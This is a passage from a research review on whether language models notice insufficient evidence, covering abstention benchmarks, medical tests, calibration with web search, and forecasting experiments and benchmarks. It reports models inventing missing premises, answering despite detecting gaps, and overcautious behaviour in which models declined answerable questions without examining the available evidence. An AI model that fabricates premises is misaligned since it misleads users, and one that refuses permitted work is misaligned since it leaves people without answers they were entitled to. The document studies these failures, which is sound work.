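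Fact-checking systems also have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, since some claims can be neither confirmed nor refuted. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. It also cites an experiment in which Atanasova and colleagues removed information from the evidence. The models detected some kinds of missing information better than others.

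### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind, evaluates 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The team also made new unanswerable questions by taking problems from three well-known mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

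Models almost always abstained on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Model size made hardly any difference to the average rate of abstention, which was nearly the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

Two of the benchmark's categories, "answer unknown" and "underspecified context", resemble irreducible and reducible uncertainty, because more detail from the user would make only the second kind of question answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models did fairly well on unknown answers but struggled in the other categories. A model may therefore recognise a question that nobody can answer but overlook a missing detail that it could have asked for.

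Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which they were built. This figure comes from only two pairs of models: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either failed to improve or got worse. The models often made up the missing premise and solved the resulting problem. They sometimes expressed doubt in their working but not in their final answer.

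Later work supports the result for more models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench. The other half included school arithmetic problems from which researchers had deleted one quantity. The instructions warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. The reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining.

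The same study tested 83 people on 24 of the questions, and they recognised unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free answers.

Models sometimes detect that a question lacks information but answer it anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. After the team trained one of these models, a version of Qwen3, on questions with missing premises, it identified the gap in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that models can also register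 internally that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

### Instructions to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when given a description of the situations that called for it. Instructions had a very large effect in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received 100 questions with no supporting text. Both models answered every question without special instructions, but declined every question when told to abstain if they lacked evidence. With the same instruction, the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62.

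A model could earn full marks in that test by declining every question, because abstention was always correct. Abstaining on only the right questions is harder. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models with and without an example of an unanswerable question. After seeing the example, the models declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to these questions had an average quality score of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The example made the models more reluctant to answer, but there was no clear sign that it helped them identify their weaker answers.

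### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. In tests from late 2026, newer models used evidence very well when they had enough of it, but the tests gave conflicting results on whether the models recognised when it was missing.

Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, asked eleven models, including Claude Fable 5, about financial regulations, most of them Mexican. On 98 questions whose retrieved text contained the full answer, seven models answered every question correctly and the weakest missed three. On 56 questions for which the search returned nothing, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%. These regulations are public, so a high score without retrieved text mostly reflects what a model remembers, while a low score could come from declining to answer or from making answers up.

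Hu and colleagues also found a problem with how such tests score models. Their search software returned text that looked relevant for 135 questions, but for 35 of these the text lacked some or all of the necessary facts. Two models both failed the same 16 questions. In 13 of those cases the answer was not in the text, and the benchmark marked the models wrong for faithfully reporting what the text did contain. AI agents carried out this audit, and no human expert checked it.

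Two tests from November 2026 had conflicting results. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks AI agents questions about four decades of satellite images and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any of them. That is the right answer to 12 of the questions, which each model attempts three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

Some of the cautious models also declined questions they should have answered. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, answered "insufficient evidence" in 38.8% of its attempts at answerable questions that required it to recognise something in an image. It usually gave up after two or three steps, often without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions all three times, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 12 of those 25 right every time. The evidence was available, but GPT-6 Astra stopped looking too early.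 A forecasting agent with the same habit would refuse questions when more research could have reduced its uncertainty.

*EgoPass-Bench* (2026) uses video from a camera worn by someone walking and asks which objects might affect the wearer's path. For 72 questions, the footage does not support a definite answer. GPT-6 Astra recognised this for 3 of them, Qwen3.8 Flash for 8, and every other model for at most one. A model that was over-cautious with satellite images almost never withheld a definite answer with video, so neither result shows how it treats missing evidence in general.

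### Medical questions without a correct option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models an explicit way to abstain, which should make abstaining easier. They took 500 four-option multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and asked the models to choose an option and state their confidence.

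| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence, original questions | Average confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 91% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 90% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 91% | 97% | 83% |

Choosing at random would have given the right response 25% of the time, so three of the five models did worse than chance. GPT-5 rarely abstained, but its confidence fell by 12 percentage points, more than any other model's, and it made the fewest confident errors. GPT-4o abstained twice as often but gave its wrong answers much higher confidence. A ranking based on abstention alone would put GPT-4o well ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5's confidence is a better warning that an answer may be wrong.

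The test is a flawed measure of whether models recognize missing information, because the researchers removed the right answer but left the patient's symptoms and test results in place. A doctor could still have worked out the diagnosis and seen that it was not on the list. "None of these" would have described the situation better than "insufficient information", and a model might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option.

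The other half of the study has a similar problem. Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the original options but added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, with GPT-5's average, for example, going from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning. There was little reason for confidence to fall, since they had not removed any details and accuracy stayed about the same, but they treat the result as a failure to take uncertainty into account.

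A low rate of abstention may be appropriate when a question is complete. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to label each option in 1,000 medical questions true, false or unknown. It chose "unknown" for about 2% of options, with lower stated confidence. It also labelled about 10% of the options wrongly, so it used "unknown" for only a small share of the options it could not label correctly.

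### Web search and stated confidence

Search should help with reducible uncertainty, both by supplying facts and by showing when none are available. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 factual questions that they could in principle answer from training, first without web search and then with it. The models stated their confidence both times, and in the second round they decided whether to search.

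| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Every model became more accurate with search, but its expected calibration error rose. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident, which would fit the finding that insufficient context encourages wrong answers. But overconfidence alone can't explain the figures. If a model is only ever overconfident, its calibration error can't be larger than its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. With search, GPT-5 had an error rate of 0.09 and a calibration error of 0.17. The other three models' calibration errors were also larger than their error rates.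 Either the models were often underconfident as well, or some of the figures are wrong.

Other figures also conflict. An accuracy of 91% implies that GPT-5 gave about 73 wrong answers, but a separate count lists 131 among the questions for which it searched alone. Search still seems to improve accuracy, since in that count it corrected 309 of GPT-5's wrong answers and made only 22 right ones wrong. The effect of search on calibration needs another study.

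Kale also asked 288 questions about current facts that had changed since the models' training, such as who now leads a company. GPT-5 searched on 92% of these questions and got 71% of all 288 right. It got none of the 23 right for which it did not search. So the model usually recognised that its knowledge might be out of date, but when it did not, nothing else corrected its answer.

### What carries over to forecasting

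In all these tests, either the missing fact exists or the experimenters know that nothing could supply it, and abstaining is clearly right. A forecaster with little evidence about a planned bridge should usually give the base rate for similar projects rather than abstain. A model trained to say "insufficient information" whenever a fact is missing could give that answer to every forecasting question, since nobody knows the answers yet.

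Missing information is also easier to notice in some of these tests than in forecasting. An arithmetic problem that omits a price is visibly incomplete, but "Will the council approve the bridge by June?" is a complete question whether the model has read 200 articles about the bridge or none. Van Buuren's experiment is closer to forecasting, because the question stays the same while the evidence shrinks. Its consistently wrong answers are a particular worry for forecasting. An answer key exposes a factual error at once, but if a model gives an event a 90% chance ten times in a row and the event does not happen, the model may simply have been unlucky. It takes many resolved data-poor questions to distinguish bad luck from bad forecasting, and some forecasting benchmarks discard questions for which a search finds too little evidence.

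On the other hand, a forecasting format may show that a model recognizes missing information even when it does not abstain. In the medical test, GPT-5 kept choosing an option but lowered its confidence from 81% to 69%. An abstention score counts each of those choices as a failure, whereas a probability score would give the model some credit for its lower confidence. Factual questions cannot establish whether the model would make the same adjustment for a future event.

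## Experiments that change the evidence behind a forecast

Like the factual tests, forecasting experiments can keep the question fixed and change what the model reads. Instead of using an answer key, researchers may record whether the model gives a forecast, compare many forecasts with what later happened, or use a simulated problem whose answer can be calculated using probability theory.

### Market data with little predictive value

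Aggarwal tested whether models become more willing to forecast when they see more data. He asked twelve models whether a price would be higher after ten trading days. The price rose in half of the 40 cases. Each model acted as an analyst's assistant and could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could predict the outcome. Aggarwal treats declining as the right choice in every case and calls any forecast a "commitment".

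| What the model saw | Share of replies that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten days earlier | 14.8% |
| A full panel of indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel contained figures traders use, such as moving averages, trading volume and the relative strength index (RSI), which measures recent momentum on a scale from 0 to 100. All of these come from past prices and volumes, so if traders have already acted on that information, the panel should hardly change the forecast.

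A second experiment, using 24 combinations of asset and date, tested whether the figures had to be true. The models gave forecasts in 37.6% of cases with a real panel and 36.8% with a panel on which every figure was false. Aggarwal compares both with a rate of 24.5% for "no panel", but according to the paper's description of its method, those models saw a short panel of real figures (the price, its change over seven days, the RSI and the trading volume). The rise of about 12 points is therefore the effect of a longer panel. In a separate run that did include a condition with no indicators, seven models gave forecasts in 0% of cases with none, 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

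The false figures were values for the same asset from another date, adjusted to agree with one another, so the models had no way to detect them. The result therefore shows that the extra forecasts did not depend on anything true about the market at the time, not that the models failed to spot fabrication. The models did reject panels that belonged to another asset, so they checked whether the data matched the asset, but many still made forecasts from data that could not predict the price.

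A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on such a test. Aggarwal therefore ran a third experiment on cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather, which added questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether the RSI was above 42.6. No model declined any of these 864 questions, and the models made one error. This rules out a general reluctance to answer, but it does not prove that the models judged what was predictable, because every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did.

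The models differed widely on the 72 questions in this experiment that Aggarwal considers unpredictable. The table shows seven of the twelve models. A few replies were unreadable, so some rows do not add up to 100%.

| Model | Gave a forecast | Searched | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 29% | 19% |
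| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 0% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

These rates are not stable traits of the models. With the real panels of the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a forecast in 46% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 13%, the reverse of their earlier order. Aggarwal attributes this to the different sets of questions. The pooled figures from the second experiment also don't show that few models changed how often they gave a forecast when the panel changed. Four models never gave one, although most of one model's replies were unreadable, and three nearly always did. Most of the effect came from the three Claude models, which gave a forecast in 1.4% of cases with the small panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether real or false.

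### Whether giving a forecast was a mistake

A forecast of 52% for a coin flip is good, but it counts as a commitment. In the first experiment, only 7.5% of replies to the full panel, or about one in seven of the forecasts, gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. The average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 points with the question alone to 7.7 with the full panel. If the outcomes were coin flips, a forecast 8 points from 50% would have an expected Brier score of 0.256, against 0.250 for a forecast of 50%. On this view, most of the "commitments" were acceptable forecasts, and the experiment mainly measured how models choose between a cautious number and a refusal.

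The actual score was worse than that. The 257 forecasts made with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281 because they tended to favor the wrong direction. When the models gave a 55% to 65% chance of a rise, the price rose 35% of the time. When they gave a 35% to 45% chance, it rose 67% of the time. But these forecasts cover at most 40 price movements, and the models agreed with one another about 90% of the time, usually predicting that a recent trend would continue. A run of reversals in those weeks could have made most of the forecasts wrong together. The result is a reason to distrust such forecasts, but not good evidence that models are generally worse than chance.

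When told to judge a question's predictability before acting, the models usually did so correctly. With the full panel, they called the question irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. After giving that label, with or without a panel, they made a forecast in only 4 of 910 cases. The instruction cut the overall rate of forecasts from 54.0% to 10.2%, whereas an equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. The option to decline was worded much like the label, so a model that had just applied the label could hardly choose anything else. Even so, the models were able to make this judgment but often did not use it unless prompted.

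Aggarwal worked alone, and the weather and sports questions are weaker than the rest of the material. The weather panels included a rain probability from numerical weather models. An AI model that read a 24% chance of rain and answered 24% may have been right, but the scoring counted that answer as a failure. Aggarwal also has no outcomes for the sports or weather questions and so could not check that they were unpredictable.

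Like the earlier question about a heavily traded share, the price questions come with plenty of data, but no amount of extra data would remove the uncertainty. The experiments therefore test how models handle plentiful data that are of little help in predicting the outcome.

### Armed conflicts with little news coverage

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), a study of war, comes closer to testing data-poor questions. It measures coverage as the number of English-language news articles per recorded event of political violence or protest. Among 22 countries between 2020 and early 2026, coverage ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold gap before rounding. Two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over a 30-day period would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. They saw only the country's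 name and the dates, and answered yes or no without giving a probability.

Llama answered "yes" to all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per event, and GPT-4o answered "no" to all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage per event. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. The study compared the language models with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that received eleven features of recent violence and no country names. In another condition, the study also gave the language models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

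The study ranks forecasters by F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of escalations the forecaster predicted. F1 gives no credit for a correct "no". Escalations followed in 132 of the 660 test cases, so a forecaster that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time but have an F1 score of zero. The last two columns of the table supplement F1 with figures derived from the paper's detailed results.

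| Forecaster | F1 score | Answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 80% | none given |
| Always "yes" | 0.33 | 20% | 20% |
| Regression on eleven features | 0.40 | 65% | 30% |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.37 | 44% | 24% |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.25 | 62% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.33 | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.17 | 64% | 16% |

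The event counts lowered both models' F1 scores, which Nemkova treats as evidence that more data made the forecasts worse. Yet both models gave more correct answers with the counts. In the least-covered countries, Llama's share of correct answers rose from 25% to 61% because it stopped answering "yes" every time. But the models did not pick out the dangerous months. Llama's "yes" answers were correct 21% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from random choice, and GPT-4o's were correct less often than that. The regression did better, but it had more useful data. It was fitted to 968 earlier cases and was given data on recent deaths, while the models were given only older event counts.

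Giving the same answer every month is also more reasonable than it looks, because a country's name does not distinguish one month from another. Llama's error was to answer "yes". Deaths escalated in 53 of the 210 cases where it did so, so the right forecast was about 25% and the best yes/no answer was "no". A model would have to answer "no" whether it put the chance at 25% or 5%, so a yes/no format cannot show whether it has recognised how little it knows.

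GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases and was right in 115. Half of the cases came from Belarus and Poland, where there were no escalations. The regression caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, but it also raised 17 false alarms. Five events are too few to show how GPT-4o handles well-covered conflicts.

The coverage measure is a poor guide to how much a model has read about a country. Ukraine had the most articles of any country, 1.1 million, but falls in the middle group because it also had the most recorded events. Poland counts as heavily covered because it had so few events. Llama's output was also "yes" for every case in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, so its answers seem to depend more on a country's reputation for war than on a shortage of news. The study shows that two older models made poor use of country names and event counts, but it leaves open whether thin coverage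 was the cause.

### The same forecast with more or less evidence behind it

Coin tosses allow a more exact test because probability theory determines how far a forecast should move. Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform prior and half of the tosses it sees are heads. It should forecast a 50% chance of heads whether it has seen 8 tosses or 64, so, as with the two ferry routes, only the update shows how much evidence is behind the forecast. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the forecast should rise to 65% after 8 earlier tosses, but only to 55% after 64.

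In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such updates to calculate how much weight a model gave its existing forecast, measured in new tosses. An ideal forecaster would give a forecast based on 64 earlier tosses a weight of 64. Across nine openly available models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight was between 20 and 53 when the model read the tosses one by one, and between 9 and 151 when it read only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In the three smallest, raising the stated total from 8 tosses to 64 should have multiplied the weight by 8, but it multiplied it by between 0.7 and 3.5. A factor below 1 means that the model gave less weight to a forecast based on 64 tosses than to one based on 8.

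The problem mostly disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and forecast from the total, which gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave them a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full list of tosses.

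Li and colleagues suggest that a model works out the weight of its evidence afresh from the text it can reread, rather than keeping a running count. If so, forecasting from news is harder than forecasting coin tosses. A prompt can state that a coin was tossed 8 times, but articles about a planned merger do not come with a number for how much weight they should get.

### Adding news to real questions

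Recent models generally forecast better on real questions with evidence than without it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models the same 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The models answered once without tools, and again with a news archive, a filtered web search or both, all limited to material published before that date. Every model improved in all three conditions with tools. With both sources, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from about 0.21 to 0.17, and the score of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from about 0.24 to 0.18. Models that read more pages tended to improve more.

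A forecaster who knows less should score worse but can remain calibrated, like Anna in the rain example. In the tests without tools, however, seven of the eight models had higher calibration error than they did with evidence, which suggests that they did not adjust their probabilities enough for what they did not know. Two problems weaken this evidence. Calibration error does not show whether forecasts were too bold or too timid. Some error can also arise by chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could show an error of about 0.05 with 287 questions in ten bins. GPT-6 Astra's error with evidence was 0.058.

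Wang and colleagues also looked for questions where evidence made the forecasts worse. They counted a question as a failure if its Brier score, averaged over the models, was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Evidence turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. Some of the 11 may be bad luck, since a reasonable forecast of 60% counts as a failure whenever the event does not happen. But the records of the agents' research also show clear mistakes. In one case, several models used a launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, a model applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin.

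An earlier study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (November 2025), tested four models on 150 questions with and without up to ten news extracts. The paper names such mistakes "rumour overweighting", when a model relies on speculation, and "recency bias", when it gives the latest headlines more weight than longer-term patterns. It gives one example of each, and neither is convincing.

The paper's example of rumour is a question about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. According to the paper's text, the news changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes", but in the full transcript the model answers "no" both before and after the news, and its probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%. The news included reports that tariffs had already reached as much as 145%, so it was reasonable for the model to raise its forecast, though 42% may have been too high.

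For recency, the question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model didn't have the index's current level. It estimated a 50% to 65% chance if the index had already reached 6,000, and 34% overall. The news put the index near 6,000, and the model raised its forecast to 54%, roughly in line with its earlier estimate for that level. The index finished below 6,050, but a single outcome doesn't show that the forecast was biased.

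A third example is more persuasive and closer to a data-poor question. A model without news was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. It identified the programme correctly and gave a probability of 58%. A search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and gets far more coverage. The model misread the question as being about the trucking show and lowered its forecast to 35%. Applications did open in March. When a subject has little coverage, a search may return material about something better known, and a model that does not detect the mismatch ends up less informed than it was before the search.

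Across all 150 questions, the news had a small and mixed effect. With the news, GPT-5 got five more questions right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got three fewer, GPT-4.1 five fewer and DeepSeek-R1 six fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Small models showed a much larger effect. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from forecasting platforms, of which 15% resolved "yes". For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, adding news raised the average forecast from 33% to 49% and worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.127. The news slightly improved the model's ability to rank likelier events above less likely ones, but this gain was far too small to offset the general rise in its forecasts.

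That rise was related to the amount of coverage. The small models' forecasts averaged 20% on questions for which the system found no articles and 46% on those for which it found three to five. Some of this difference may be justified, because events that are about to happen attract more reporting. But the average forecast over all the questions was 49%, while 15% of the events happened. This suggests that the model treated coverage itself as a sign that the event was likely.

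### Repeated reports

Several articles that repeat the same story may contain no more evidence than one. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because the two outlets had used the same agency story or had the same owner. A forecaster that counts each copy as a separate confirmation will become too confident.

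Lu and Zhang found that invented articles supporting one outcome moved forecasts towards it, and that more articles moved them further. Because the articles differed in content, this result does not show the effect of repetition alone. Metales and colleagues tested repetition alone, but with factual claims instead of forecasts. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on knowledge from training, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims that the models accepted.

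| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as strong support, and the warning had no significant effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to respond fully to the warning, and when the researchers allowed it to answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim that came with the warning. But when each claim appeared in three different wordings without the warning, it accepted all 80. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a similar finding, that paraphrased repetition can persuade models more than distinct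 supporting documents do.

Unlike these tests, the problems in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) have an exact answer for how much a repeated report should raise a probability. Suppose a yes/no fact is equally likely to be true or false, and each report on it is right 65% of the time. One report that it is true raises its probability to 65%. Three independent reports raise it to 86%, but three exact copies leave it at 65%. If the reports share some of their errors, the probability falls between 65% and 86%. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, three reports count as about 1.7 independent ones, which gives 74%.

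The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave repeated reports almost exactly the right weight at every level of dependence. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports, which in the example would give a probability of 86% instead of 65%. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and moved too little from its starting probability. The two accurate models reasoned before answering and the other two had reasoning switched off, so the difference in accuracy may be due to that setting as much as to the models themselves.

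Shao and colleagues therefore show that the best recent models can do the calculation when given the inputs. But news articles rarely state how much they depend on one another. A forecaster has to infer that from shared wording, credits and quotations, and the experiment did not test whether models can do this.

### Ignoring thin evidence and overrating what there is

On a question with little data, a forecaster can start too far from the base rate or move too far when it finds some evidence. Qwen2.5-7B made both errors. Before it read any news, its average forecast was 18 percentage points above the 15% of questions that resolved "yes", and the news added another 16. The model could not have predicted the exact rate, but a forecaster that accounted for most such questions resolving "no" would have started lower.

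The evidence for the second error is more direct, because researchers changed the material and observed the effect on the answers. Models gave forecasts more readily after seeing market indicators with little predictive value, and accepted a claim more readily after reading it three times. But the same models rejected data about the wrong asset, and one rejected repeated claims when it was clear that they came from one source. The models seem better at judging whether material is on the right subject than how much it should change a forecast.

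There is less evidence for the first error, and it comes mainly from small models whose updates about a coin hardly depended on the number of tosses, and from the higher calibration error of newer models without tools. The conflict study's results fit the same pattern but cannot establish it, because its models could not give a probability.

A model that overrates what it reads would benefit from discounting new material. But on the 287 questions from 2026, a general discount would probably have done more harm than good, since evidence corrected 41 failures and caused only 11. Those questions concerned prominent events, for which a search usually finds something relevant. On an obscure question, the search may return only copies, speculation or articles about a namesake, and a model that discounts such material still needs a sensible base rate.

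## What scored forecasts on real events show

Benchmarks and tournaments score forecasts on real questions once the outcomes are known. But they seldom record how much evidence a forecaster had on each question, and their organisers mostly choose questions that many people follow.

### Where accuracy stands

In two prominent public comparisons, the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as skilled people. One is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often show a gap that large by chance. The others had p-values between 0.14 and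 0.16. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

Some ForecastBench questions use regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. Others come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on the platform questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute concedes its main point, that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters usually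 do better in teams.

It also objects that ForecastBench lacks the "sparse-data problems" that its clients bring, citing a question on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, when both players have long records. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Copying a well-calibrated price makes a system look well calibrated, but an obscure question usually has no price to copy.

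The other comparison is a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Developers enter bots, and a hand-picked team of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. For the spring estimate, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead.

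These results describe only the best systems. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four professionals individually beat every bot. The questions are also short-term. The 297 questions Metaculus used to score the bots in spring resolved between January and May 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

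### How a good average can hide the problem

Suppose a model answers 200 yes/no questions and gives every answer 80% confidence. It finds plenty of evidence on 100 of them and gets 95 right. On the other 100 it finds little evidence and gets 65 right. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. But it is underconfident by 15 percentage points where it found plenty of evidence and overconfident by 15 points where it found little.

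| Questions | Right answers | Brier score at 80% confidence | Brier score if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of evidence | 95 of 100 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Little evidence | 65 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All | 160 of 200 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

On the questions with little data, the model scores 0.25, the same as if it had forecast 50% every time. Its forecasts contain some information about the outcomes, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit.

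The mix of questions also affects the result. If 180 of the 200 questions had plenty of evidence, the same model would be right about 92% of the time and would look underconfident overall, although it would still be overconfident on the other 20. A benchmark of mostly well-documented questions can therefore make a model look underconfident even when its most serious errors come from overconfidence.

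### Which questions benchmarks include

Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket list events that people want to bet on, and researchers then narrow the selection. *Forecast-Dojo*, a benchmark that replays past events with dated news, started with 13,920 Polymarket events for its evaluation period. Requiring each market to last at least eight days left 7,590, requiring steady trading left 423, and removing markets with uninformative price histories left 378. Finally, an AI judge reviewed the news available two days before each market closed and removed events that had too little evidence or whose outcome had leaked into the articles, leaving 230.

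The judge applied a version of the sufficient-context test that Joren and colleagues developed for factual questions. Its instructions define evidence as sufficient if it would let a careful reader reach a confident, well-calibrated belief, which for a yes/no question means a probability closer to 0 or 1. A question with hundreds of articles but evenly balanced evidence could fail this test, so the filter may remove some questions with irreducible uncertainty as well as those with little coverage. That suits a benchmark of how well agents use evidence, but it excludes many of the questions on which an agent should say it has too little information.

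For *PROPHET*, Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025) collected Polymarket questions that resolved in January 2025 and a large set of news articles for each one. To filter the questions, they had a language model estimate how much more likely the actual outcome would be if the event in an article had happened than if it had not. A question entered the main set if this difference in probability exceeded 0.7 for at least one article. In total, 612 questions passed and only 43 failed.

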